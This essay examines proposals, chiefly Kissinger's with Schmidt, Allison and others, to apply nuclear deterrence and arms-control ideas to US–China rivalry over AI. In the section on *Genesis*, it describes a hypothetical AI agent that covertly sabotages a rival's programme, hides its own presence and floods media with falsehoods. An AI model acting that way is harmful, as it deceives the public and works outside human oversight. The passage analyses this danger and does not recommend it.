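# Deterrence doctrine for artificial intelligence: nuclear strategy applied to rivalry between states

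## Nuclear deterrence and arms control: the ideas being borrowed

Deterrence doctrine for artificial intelligence is a set of proposals for using concepts first developed for nuclear weapons to manage rivalry between states over advanced AI, especially between the United States and China. Henry Kissinger, the strategist and former US Secretary of State, spent his last years arguing that governments and AI companies needed a shared doctrine of this kind. Other writers have since proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI.

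These proposals rely heavily on Cold War terms, so the argument over them is partly about what those terms meant and how well they served. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison called the lessons of the nuclear era the best guidance available to leaders facing AI, but conceded that the differences between the two technologies matter at least as much as the similarities. Strategists at the time disagreed about most of the central concepts behind those lessons, and historians still do.

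### How a threat deters

Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. A state can do this by threatening to retaliate (punishment) or by making the act unlikely to succeed (denial). To deter an invasion, for example, it can threaten to destroy the invader's cities, or it can station enough troops on the border to stop the attack. Pure denial is hard to tell apart from ordinary defence. Most governments combine punishment and denial, but according to RAND's *What Deters and Why* (2018), some of the classic theorists thought denial more persuasive, because an aggressor can see a defending army but has to guess whether the other side would retaliate.

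A deterrent threat requires capability, credibility and communication. Capability is the state's ability to respond, and credibility is the degree to which the other side believes that it would carry out the threat. Communication means that the other side knows which act will bring a response and roughly what the response will be.

Strategists struggled most with making threats credible. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books shaped the field, pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that nobody doubts a country will defend its own soil, but a promise to fight for another country's can easily sound like a bluff. He borrowed an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a maker of explosives walks unharmed past the London police with a flask of nitroglycerin in his pocket. The police leave him alone because they believe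 he would set it off. Governments cannot easily acquire that reputation, so Schelling advised them to make it impossible to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to the exposed island of Quemoy, where they could hardly withdraw under fire or be abandoned by the United States.

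Strategists often reduce all this to a comparison of expected values. Let G be what an actor expects to gain from an act, C the cost of the response, and p the probability, in the actor's own estimate, that the response will come. The threat deters when

p × C > G

If an actor stands to gain 10 from acting and lose 100 if punished, a 20% chance of punishment gives an expected loss of 20, and the actor holds back. At 5%, the expected loss is only 5, and the actor goes ahead. The break-even point is 10%. A severe enough punishment can therefore deter even when it is quite doubtful, but not when it is almost certain not to come. Denial reduces the expected gain. If good defences cut the chance of success to 40%, the expected gain falls from 10 to 4, and a 5% chance of punishment is enough to deter.

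The formula leaves out what a leader expects to lose by doing nothing. The RAND analysts stress that leaders compare an attack with their alternatives, which sometimes look worse. Suppose the actor expects to lose 15 by waiting. Acting is then worth 25 relative to waiting, and even the 20% threat fails. Soviet leaders reasoned in roughly this way when they considered invading Afghanistan in 1979. They feared losing a client state so much that they played down the risks of invading. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the standard case of a government going ahead despite strong evidence that it would lose. In most of the cases that scholars have studied, there was also no single moment of decision at which a leader could have made this calculation. The inequality shows what a threat has to achieve, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular threat will work.

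### Second strikes, mutual destruction and crisis stability

A threat of nuclear punishment does little to deter an enemy that can destroy the weapons before anyone fires them. Strategists therefore distinguished a first strike, an opening nuclear attack, from a second strike, retaliation after absorbing one. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic statement of what deterrence requires: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it."

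In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief, then held by almost everyone, including Kissinger, that peace was more or less automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the air force dispersed the ten planes and put them in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack. A retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate made and transmitted, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. Because the odds multiply, a weapon with an 80% chance at each of the last five hurdles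 would complete its mission about one time in three.

The United States responded by spreading its weapons across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who found a weakness in one would still face the others. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara could then declare that after a Soviet surprise attack the country could still retaliate with a strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964). The Soviet Union was also acquiring a second-strike capability. According to Kissinger and Allison, by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Strategists called it mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being struck first.

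MAD does not by itself make a crisis safe. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined how two rational opponents might frighten each other into war. Each side has some small reason to fear an attack. Each also knows that the other has the same fear and might strike first because of it. This gives both more reason to fear an attack, and the cycle repeats. Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, prevents this cycle from starting. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither can protect itself by striking first.

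Schelling feared a pre-emptive attack, which is made against an enemy who seems about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied on pre-empting an American attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon to launch, was preventive. A secure second-strike capability removes much of the temptation to pre-empt, but it does not protect a rival that has yet to acquire one, and an opponent may prefer to attack such a rival early.

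Fear of a first strike can also affect a state's behavior over months or years. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) argues that a worried state may put its forces on alert within hours, move missiles within months, and build more of them within years. Early in 1962, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton thinks this was part of the reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

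Critics have long objected that wars come from political quarrels and that the arrangement of missiles matters much less. Wohlstetter himself made this objection in 1988. Acton replies that defenders of stability never thought otherwise, and that they wanted to make sure nobody would feel pressed to fire first if relations broke down for some other reason. That seems right, but it makes stability a modest achievement, since it removes one cause of war without settling the underlying quarrel.

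### Kissinger and limited nuclear war

Kissinger entered this debate as a young Harvard academic. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration had announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which a serious Communist attack might bring an all-out nuclear response. In the inequality, C was vast, but p was close to zero for a small act of aggression. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), Kissinger argued that the policy left Moscow free to make minor conquests, because no president would risk the country's destruction over one of them. Time's *Kissinger*, a magazine profile from the Nixon years, quoted him making this point: "It does not make sense to threaten suicide in order to prevent eventual death."

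The book's remedy was limited war, including the use of smaller nuclear weapons against military targets on the battlefield. Kissinger argued that clear limits, constant diplomacy and a rational opponent would keep the fighting from spreading. Gyamba (2026), in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away*, compares this view with the response of Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist scholar of international politics at the time. Morgenthau praised Kissinger for bringing military and political thinking back together but doubted that the conditions for a limited nuclear war could exist. He argued that the fighting would have to take place in large, thinly populated areas, since otherwise nobody could tell an attack on an army from an attack on a city. Leaders on both sides would also need unfailing judgement and restraint throughout.

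Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later put the difficulty more bluntly when he criticised a proposal that Schelling sent to President Kennedy in 1961 for using a few nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin to signal resolve. Nitze asked what would happen if the United States used three, the Soviets used six, and the United States then used twelve. Sooner or later, he argued, somebody would stop signalling and go for the advantage of a full first strike. Gavin (2026) recounts the exchange in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* and finds it hard to see what was stabilising about Schelling's plan. Nitze's objection applies at least as well to Kissinger's plan, and Kissinger never really answered it.

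In *The Necessity for Choice* (1960), Kissinger turned to the psychology of threats. Michael Krepon's *The Psychology of Deterrence* (2014) collects some of the passages, including the remark that a bluff the enemy takes seriously deters better than a real threat the enemy takes for a bluff. Kissinger's book also shows how badly a strategist can misjudge a rival's progress. Like many others, he believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in missiles, but the gap did not exist.

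Kissinger became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, and later Secretary of State as well. By then the United States had lost the superiority on which the arguments in his earlier books relied, and in office he moved away from limited nuclear war and towards negotiation. In 2007, long out of government, he joined a bipartisan call for a world without nuclear weapons. He had once argued for using them on the battlefield, but he had come to think that relying on them at all was becoming too dangerous.

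### Arms control from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or capabilities, usually with some means of checking compliance, known as verification. The first and most ambitious attempt at nuclear arms control came in 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, a new international authority would be the sole owner of atomic weapons. The United States would share its nuclear secrets and hand over its bombs, and no state would build its own. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until controls were working while the Soviet Union gave up its own programme. It would also have denied Moscow a veto over the punishment of violators. Three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Kissinger and Allison conclude from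 the episode that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use against its survival.

The later efforts that succeeded were more modest. In an essay that the journal *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005 as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling argued that a country could take its own military strength seriously and still think about "collaborating with our enemies to improve it". The aim was to make surprise attack less tempting, which did not always mean fewer weapons. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates this with a ceiling on missile numbers. In the example, a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To cut the country's force to 100, an enemy needs 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, 800 if it starts with 400, and 2,400 if it starts with 800.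 If both sides have equal numbers, a disarming first strike is therefore feasible under a low ceiling but not under a high one.

The same reasoning produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers agreed to limit their defences against missiles and so deliberately remain vulnerable to each other. If each side has 1,000 missiles and an attacker can destroy 900 of the other side's before launch, the remaining 100 are still enough to deter. But if the attacker also has interceptors that can stop 100 missiles, it can block the entire retaliation. The same interceptors would make little difference against a full attack of 1,000. Such defences therefore protect only the side that strikes first, and both sides would know this in a crisis.

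Cost was another argument against defences. The air force general Glenn Kent spent most of a year in the 1960s studying every means of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, reports the study's finding that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defences with a larger attack for less money, so the defender would lose a race between defence and offence.

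Kissinger personally negotiated much of the 1972 settlement through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alongside the official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). At the Moscow summit in May, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, and an interim agreement that capped missile launchers. Gavin describes mutual vulnerability as arguably the intellectual basis of these agreements, but doubts that Washington ever wholly accepted it. The United States had also promised to defend distant allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and a country that openly accepts its own vulnerability has trouble making such a promise believable. The United States therefore pursued both stability and coercion. Acton thinks it unlikely that the United States has ever given up the option of pre-emption. It withdrew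 from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

More agreements on offensive weapons followed. A second SALT treaty in 1979 set further limits on launchers, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 brought actual cuts. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,400 in 1986 to roughly 12,500 by the mid-2020s, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia and US Enter a World With No Nuclear Limits*. Kissinger and Allison think the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 was perhaps more consequential than any of these. Moscow and Washington had both concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries threatened them. Today 186 states have pledged not to build nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them.

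Rivals have also used confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. Advance notice of missile tests is another example. These measures commit governments to much less than treaties do, and they tend to remain available when treaties fail.

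Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, in 2010. It held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied. Trump said the United States would seek a better treaty, and American officials want it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first.

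In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces this wording to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it. They announced no arms control talks, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Those who want to build a doctrine for AI on the nuclear model are therefore borrowing from a treaty system that has largely lapsed.

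### Frontier AI, compute and superintelligence

Three terms from the AI side recur in the debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run these models. It interests strategists because chips and data centres are physical objects, like missiles and uranium plants, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Superintelligence, in the sense that matters for deterrence, means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general, so an official statement about "superintelligence" may refer only to models already on sale.

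## What Kissinger and his co-authors proposed for AI

Kissinger came to AI late and by chance. In 2016 he tried to skip a lecture on the subject at the Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of American and European leaders. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, stopped him at the door and persuaded him to go back. In TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021), Kissinger says he then took part in seminars of four or five people every few weeks, and later spent a year of Sunday afternoons working on a book. By the time he died in November 2023, aged 100, he had worked on two books and several articles about AI, most of them with Schmidt.

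### From the Enlightenment to deterrence

Kissinger wrote the first of these texts alone. *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which The Atlantic published in June 2018, is about human reason and does not mention deterrence. A lecture about a program that learned Go by playing against itself had led Kissinger to wonder what would become of societies that relied on machines whose conclusions nobody could explain. He thought AI might misread its instructions, change what people value, or reach correct answers without being able to explain them. The only policy he suggested was a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. He complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses for security and intelligence than its effect on human beings.

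A year later Kissinger had turned to security. In *The Metamorphosis* (2019), he, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's new college of computing, argued that hardly any of the assumptions behind nuclear deterrence would hold once AI played a significant part in national security. Arms control had depended on disclosure. But if an AI system works out a new weapon or tactic, much of its value depends on the rival not knowing about it, and a government that describes it in negotiations loses that value. They expected states to hide as much as they could, which "could mean absolute insecurity". The only remedy they could yet offer was the ability to disconnect an AI system from its network.

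### The argument from opacity

In *The Age of AI* (2021), the same three authors turned this worry into a case for talks. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Rivals are more likely to stay at peace when each knows roughly what the other has and what it intends.
2. AI and cyber capabilities are hard to see, hard to count and faster than human thought, so rivals lose much of this knowledge.
3. A government that does not know will assume the worst, and will arm or even strike on that assumption.
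4. Rivals can recover some of the knowledge by explaining their doctrines to each other, provided they start before a crisis.

The first step is based on an interpretation of the Cold War. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an essay on the book, Gardels attributes the absence of nuclear war to constant contact between leaders and to arms control talks that produced reliable counts of warheads and launchers. Kissinger made a similar point when he and Schmidt gave the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), recalling that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted".

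Knowledge calms a rival only when the facts are reassuring, as they were once each superpower could see that its own retaliatory force would survive an attack. If Acton is right, true information about American war plans helped to bring on the Cuban missile crisis. If China learned that an American laboratory was a year ahead in a technology that both governments considered decisive, the news might well alarm it. So the first step also needs a balance that neither side has a strong reason to upset. Kissinger and his co-authors saw this difficulty and asked at what point superiority in AI would stop mattering, and how much inferiority would still count in a crisis, but they did not answer either question.

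The second step is easier to defend. Troops, ships and missile silos can be located, but a cyberattack can travel over a civilian network from an address nobody can trace. Gizmodo's summary of the book quotes the authors' warning that even the states using an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is", in which case they could not disclose its power to a rival. Kissinger gave TIME the example of a war in which both sides fly AI fighter planes. Nobody has tested them against each other on a large scale, so nobody can tell what would happen. The example reminded him of the mobilisation plans of 1914, which no government could stop on its own side without putting itself at a disadvantage.

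*The Metamorphosis* left open whether ignorance of a rival's strength makes war more likely. That was right, because an unsure government might strike early or might hold back for fear of what it would meet. By 2021 Kissinger and his co-authors had concluded that ignorance does make war more likely. The missile gap, which Kissinger himself once believed in, gives them some support because it shows how readily informed people assume the worst when they lack knowledge. But it supports the prediction of an arms race better than the prediction of a war.

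The last step conflicts with a point Kissinger and his co-authors made in 2019, that secrecy is an advantage and talks give it away. Kissinger admitted at the Council on Foreign Relations that a government that warns a rival about a danger may teach the rival something it had not yet developed. His solution was to keep the exchange general. The book calls for negotiations that let both sides know "in general terms" what the other is doing. In a 2023 interview with The Economist, quoted in the Morning Star, he spoke of "baby steps towards arms control", with each side showing the other "controllable material about capabilities". A government could explain when it would use an AI weapon, and who would decide, without revealing how the weapon worked.

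That division is sensible, but it makes verification difficult. Kissinger and his co-authors also wanted the major powers to compete "within a framework of verifiable limits". Inspectors cannot verify intentions the way they can count missile silos, so the powers would need to disclose more than doctrine.

### The recommendations in *The Age of AI*

Gardels quotes the practical proposals at some length. In summary:

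- Leaders of rival states should be prepared to speak with one another regularly.
- The leading AI and cyber powers should compare their doctrines and look for points of correspondence, so that each understands the other's motives and red lines.
- Nuclear states should review their fail-safe systems, with particular attention to cyberattacks on early warning and on nuclear command and control.
- Rivals should agree on ways to give leaders as much time as possible to decide in a crisis.
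- Human beings should bear final responsibility for deploying advanced weapons, and no AI should take an irreversible strategic action faster than people can decide on it.
- The major AI powers should keep the technology from states or groups that want it for "unacceptably destructive purposes", using diplomacy and the threat of force.

The proposals on decision time and human responsibility are the most clearly reasoned. A state that fears an attack too fast for any human to analyse can protect itself by letting a machine respond, but its rival then faces a faster opponent and has the same reason to automate. In the TIME interview, Kissinger called this a vicious circle, in which commanders have an incentive to make a system automatic but do not want it to act on a judgement they would not have made. The problem is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, except that a person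 who can feel fear and hesitate may no longer make the final decision.

Schmidt proposed that the major powers accept mutual limits on how fast their systems run. He worried most about launch-on-warning, in which a computer starts a war in response to signs, possibly false, that one has begun. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that nuclear strategists had worked out their doctrines after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he wanted the conversation about AI to take place before a comparable tragedy. But a speed limit would be difficult to agree on, because a state that secretly kept its systems fast would gain most in the crises the limit was meant for, and its rival would know this. Neither man specified a limit in minutes or proposed a way to verify compliance.

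Schmidt has also become more permissive about ordinary weapons. At a Harvard forum in November 2024, he and Graham Allison called automatic weapon systems "the most obvious restriction that should be agreed to", according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). Since then the war in Ukraine, where companies that Schmidt founded develop drones, has pushed operators further from the fighting. In *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, a 2026 interview with Gardels, he expected humans to be "on the loop", supervising a system and stepping in when something looked wrong, without necessarily approving each shot. The book's wording allows this, because a commander who sends out a swarm of drones has still decided to deploy it, but the principle now requires much less of conventional forces than a reader in 2021 would have supposed.

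He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for a good reason. For seventy years, he told Gardels, stability has depended on a few people having a few minutes to question a system's output. He fears a machine that works exactly as designed but acts on bad data, faster than anyone can stop it. Giving the people in charge more time would reduce this danger, which better engineering would not remove.

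### The plan of 2023 and the case against a pause

By the spring of 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and Kissinger was giving interviews about it. He told CBS that he was trying to call attention to AI's importance, as he had once done for nuclear weapons. Bove (2023) reports in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* that in the same interview he called AI "a totally new problem intellectually", explaining that strategists in earlier arms races could at least form plausible theories about how to prevail. Fortune (2023) also quotes his fear that machines might one day inflict "global pestilence". Later that year he and Schmidt went to Beijing to urge Xi Jinping to reach an agreement with the United States on AI and nuclear decisions.

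*The Path to AI Arms Control*, which he and Allison published in October, is the most practical of the texts. It proposed that Joe Biden and Xi meet privately the next month, at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each would tell the other how he personally assessed the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. The group would follow the model of unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy, with members chosen for their judgement and not formally endorsed by their governments.

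At home, the president and Congress would set up a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. The commission would be modelled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had led. It would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the compute needed to train large models and tests for extreme risks before release. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI programmes would come later, along with an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

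Kissinger and Allison wanted the United States and China to start negotiating at once. They thought only these two countries then had the talent, research institutes and compute to train the most sophisticated models, so the two had a brief opportunity to set rules. Because AI was digital, mostly in private hands and spreading quickly, they argued, countries could not take decades to negotiate, as they had over missiles. Governments had to agree on restraints before they built AI into their security systems.

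Kissinger rejected the idea of stopping AI development early on. In a 2019 Bush Center interview, *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope*, he said that AI was "out of the box" and nobody could abolish it. In *The Age of AI*, he and his co-authors argued that if the United States and its allies halted work on AI weapons, the result would be "a less balanced world" in which democracies had less say over the most powerful capabilities. This argument applies to one side stopping alone and does not address a halt that both sides observe.

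Kissinger and Allison considered three proposals. Elon Musk wanted a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. In their view, all three repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear era because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power, they argued, had ever chosen not to develop a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, close allies under American protection, had built their own nuclear weapons.

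This argument is persuasive against abolition and a global body, and the failure of the Baruch Plan supports it. It is much weaker against a pause. Two governments can agree to stop something for six months without any authority above them, just as the superpowers agreed to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere and to limit their missile defences. Kissinger and Allison cite both agreements as successes. The example of Britain and France shows that allies may not trust a promise of protection, but it doesn't show that rivals can't reach an agreement. A better objection to a pause is that neither side could be sure the other had stopped. Kissinger and Allison could have made this objection, since they stress how hard AI is to observe, but it would also have counted against their own hopes for arms control.

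The distinction they draw between a global authority and an agency like the IAEA is also smaller than it appears. Baruch's authority would have owned the dangerous technology, while the IAEA checks what states do with theirs. But the nonproliferation treaty makes those inspections compulsory only for states that have renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency on the same pattern could help Washington and Beijing keep advanced AI from everyone else, but it would do little to restrain the two of them.

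### *Genesis* and the fear of second place

Kissinger also wrote a book, *Genesis*, and a Foreign Affairs article, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer. Both appeared in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death.

Kissinger and his co-authors describe secrecy about AI as a policy that states and companies now choose. Developers already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet. The authors expect that some will "go dark" and stop publishing their research, or publish false results to mislead rivals. They recall the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who guessed in 1942 that the United States was building an atomic bomb because American and British papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing. Flyorov knew what the silence meant, but with AI, a rival may not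 even know what to measure. Larger models do not always beat smaller ones, strength in one field is a poor predictor of strength in another, and a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. Governments may therefore be wrong about who is ahead, but they would still fear losing a lead they believed they had.

Kissinger and his co-authors take this fear further. They suggest that whoever first acquires superintelligence might want above all to stop anyone else from doing so, and would expect its rivals to think the same. Short of war, it could use the AI itself for sabotage. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm uncovered in 2010 and believed to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI agent might damage a rival's programme while hiding its presence so well that scientists would look for the cause in the wrong places. It might also flood the rival's media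 with alarming falsehoods until the public turned against AI research. Leaders who expect such attacks would "prioritize speed and secrecy over safety", and might deploy AI too early in the hope of deterring interference. The article describes these dangers without recommending sabotage or suggesting how to respond to it.

Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, a review for The Spectator, describes two proposals in *Genesis*. One is for the United States and China to draw up a joint protocol for managing the dangers of AI. The other is for a supranational body that could license AI production facilities and regulate how they operate. The second proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article in which Kissinger and Allison dismissed a global body as a proposal that had already failed. Kissinger may have changed his mind, or his co-authors may have disagreed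 with each other. *Genesis* is not optimistic. It gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right and says that a stable balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort".

Over six years, Kissinger's main worry shifted from the human mind to rival states. In *The Metamorphosis*, he and his co-authors insisted that AI had no independent intent or goals, but in 2024 they were imagining it as a practically independent political and military force. The proposed remedies changed least, with some kind of commission of distinguished people appearing in 2018, 2021 and 2023.

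### How far this is a doctrine

Kissinger's writings on AI specify neither a forbidden act nor a penalty, whereas massive retaliation, though it lacked credibility, specified both. Schmidt came closest to naming a forbidden act when he said at the Harvard forum that people should stop once they no longer know what self-improving systems are doing, but he attached no penalty to continuing. *The Age of AI* comes closest to naming a penalty with its threat of force, but that threat is directed at those trying to acquire the technology and does not apply to what the United States and China do to each other. The book also leaves open who would judge a purpose "unacceptably destructive". Nobody could use these texts to put figures on the gain, the cost and the probability of a response in the deterrence inequality.

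Kissinger came closest to stating a principle when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that no country or group of countries should achieve hegemony. He added that AI was changing both the definition of hegemony and the means of resisting it, and that this needed study. His remarks would not reassure a Chinese strategist who read them together with Schmidt's at the same event. Schmidt said that if machines came to think as well as people, the United States would want to reach that point first, so that nobody else could use them against it.

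Most of what Kissinger and his co-authors proposed were confidence-building measures. These are a reasonable place to start, since the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow also came before the major arms control treaties. The proposals should be judged by whether they reduce misunderstanding, because they were not specific enough to deter.

Reiss asked how the supranational body would ensure compliance and punish violators, and whether other states would accept a subordinate place in an order arranged by Washington and Beijing. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, a short notice for the US Army War College, found little in *The Age of AI* that was new to informed readers, but thought its implications for national security deserved attention. Marc Rotenberg, who runs a research centre on AI policy, admired the 2018 essay but objected in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published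 in Issues in Science and Technology, that the book had dropped the essay's warning about machines making faster and larger mistakes. That seems too harsh, given how much Kissinger and his co-authors say about automatic weapons.

The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, admires this late work and supports its aims. Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) writes that "we desperately need" someone of Kissinger's breadth to do for AI what *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* did for the bomb, which implies that Kissinger's own books on AI had not done it. Ferguson also makes a more definite proposal, that the United States and China stop the spread of AI models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that found serious flaws in widely used software. This threshold is specific enough to debate, unlike "unacceptably destructive purposes".

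Kissinger and Schmidt answered the charge of vagueness before most of the reviews appeared. When TIME asked about the next step, Kissinger said that "a number of little groups" should start by asking questions. He had seen this work when nuclear weapons were new, and professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on Saturday afternoons to ask what to do about them and came up with arms control. Schmidt said that the book laid out the problems for such groups to solve. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger admitted that when he started he had not known even the outlines of an answer.

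This is a fair defence of a first book. The nuclear strategists needed years of argument, and Kissinger's own early contribution, limited nuclear war, was specific and probably wrong. It is a weaker defence of the work as a whole, because Kissinger and his co-authors also insisted that time was short. In 2021 Schmidt expected machines to begin setting their own objectives in about fifteen years. Two years later Kissinger and Allison cited experts who expected it within five. They also thought AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. If they were right, it was also moving too fast for strategists to spend years working out a doctrine in Saturday seminars.

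## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison admitted three large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI is digital and its essence "is conceptual". AI is also moving too fast for decades of negotiation, so they wanted talks to start at once.

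An early start does not help if a borrowed idea depends on a physical fact about bombs that has no counterpart in AI. Nuclear strategists could assume that there were warheads to count, test explosions to detect, forces that could survive an attack, and a scarce material that every bomb builder had to obtain first. AI has a fairly good counterpart for the scarce material, but poor ones or none for the rest.

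People have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but according to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear analogy appears to have become the dominant one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, to race for advanced AI. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

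### Who builds it, and how fast it changes

Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to figures cited in *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). During the Cold War, the American military often developed technology first and industry adapted it later. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that the military now relies much more on civilian inventions. A president could order a cut in warheads but has to restrain competing firms to slow AI development.

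Gibbons compares the heads of AI firms with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person can make a decision that might harm millions. But a missile kills within about half an hour of the order, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when people misuse it after its release. She quotes a Foreign Affairs essay arguing that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

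Nuclear weapons also developed quickly. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a weapon in 1945. Agreement on limiting their spread took decades, and the nonproliferation treaty came into force only in 1970. Weapons changed enormously in that time, but negotiators still knew what counted as a warhead. A treaty written around this year's leading AI models might cover only ordinary commercial software by the time anyone ratified it.

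### Is there an AI warhead?

Trained models, the obvious counterpart to warheads, are harder to limit by number. New START could hold each side to 1,550 deployed warheads because making a warhead takes a factory. A limit of 1,550 copies of a model would mean very little, since anyone who has the file can make another copy. A rival would want to know what the model can do and how many chips are available to run it.

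Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a first, crude version is worth. In their AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even the oldest design transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as it does with aircraft carriers or engines. This somewhat overstates the value of a basic nuclear force. Wohlstetter's ten obsolete bombers, for example, would have deterred nobody. Still, an old bomb can destroy a city, whereas an old model is merely worse than a new one. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage. Much of the case for MAIM depends on this idea, which they consider ambiguous and unproven.

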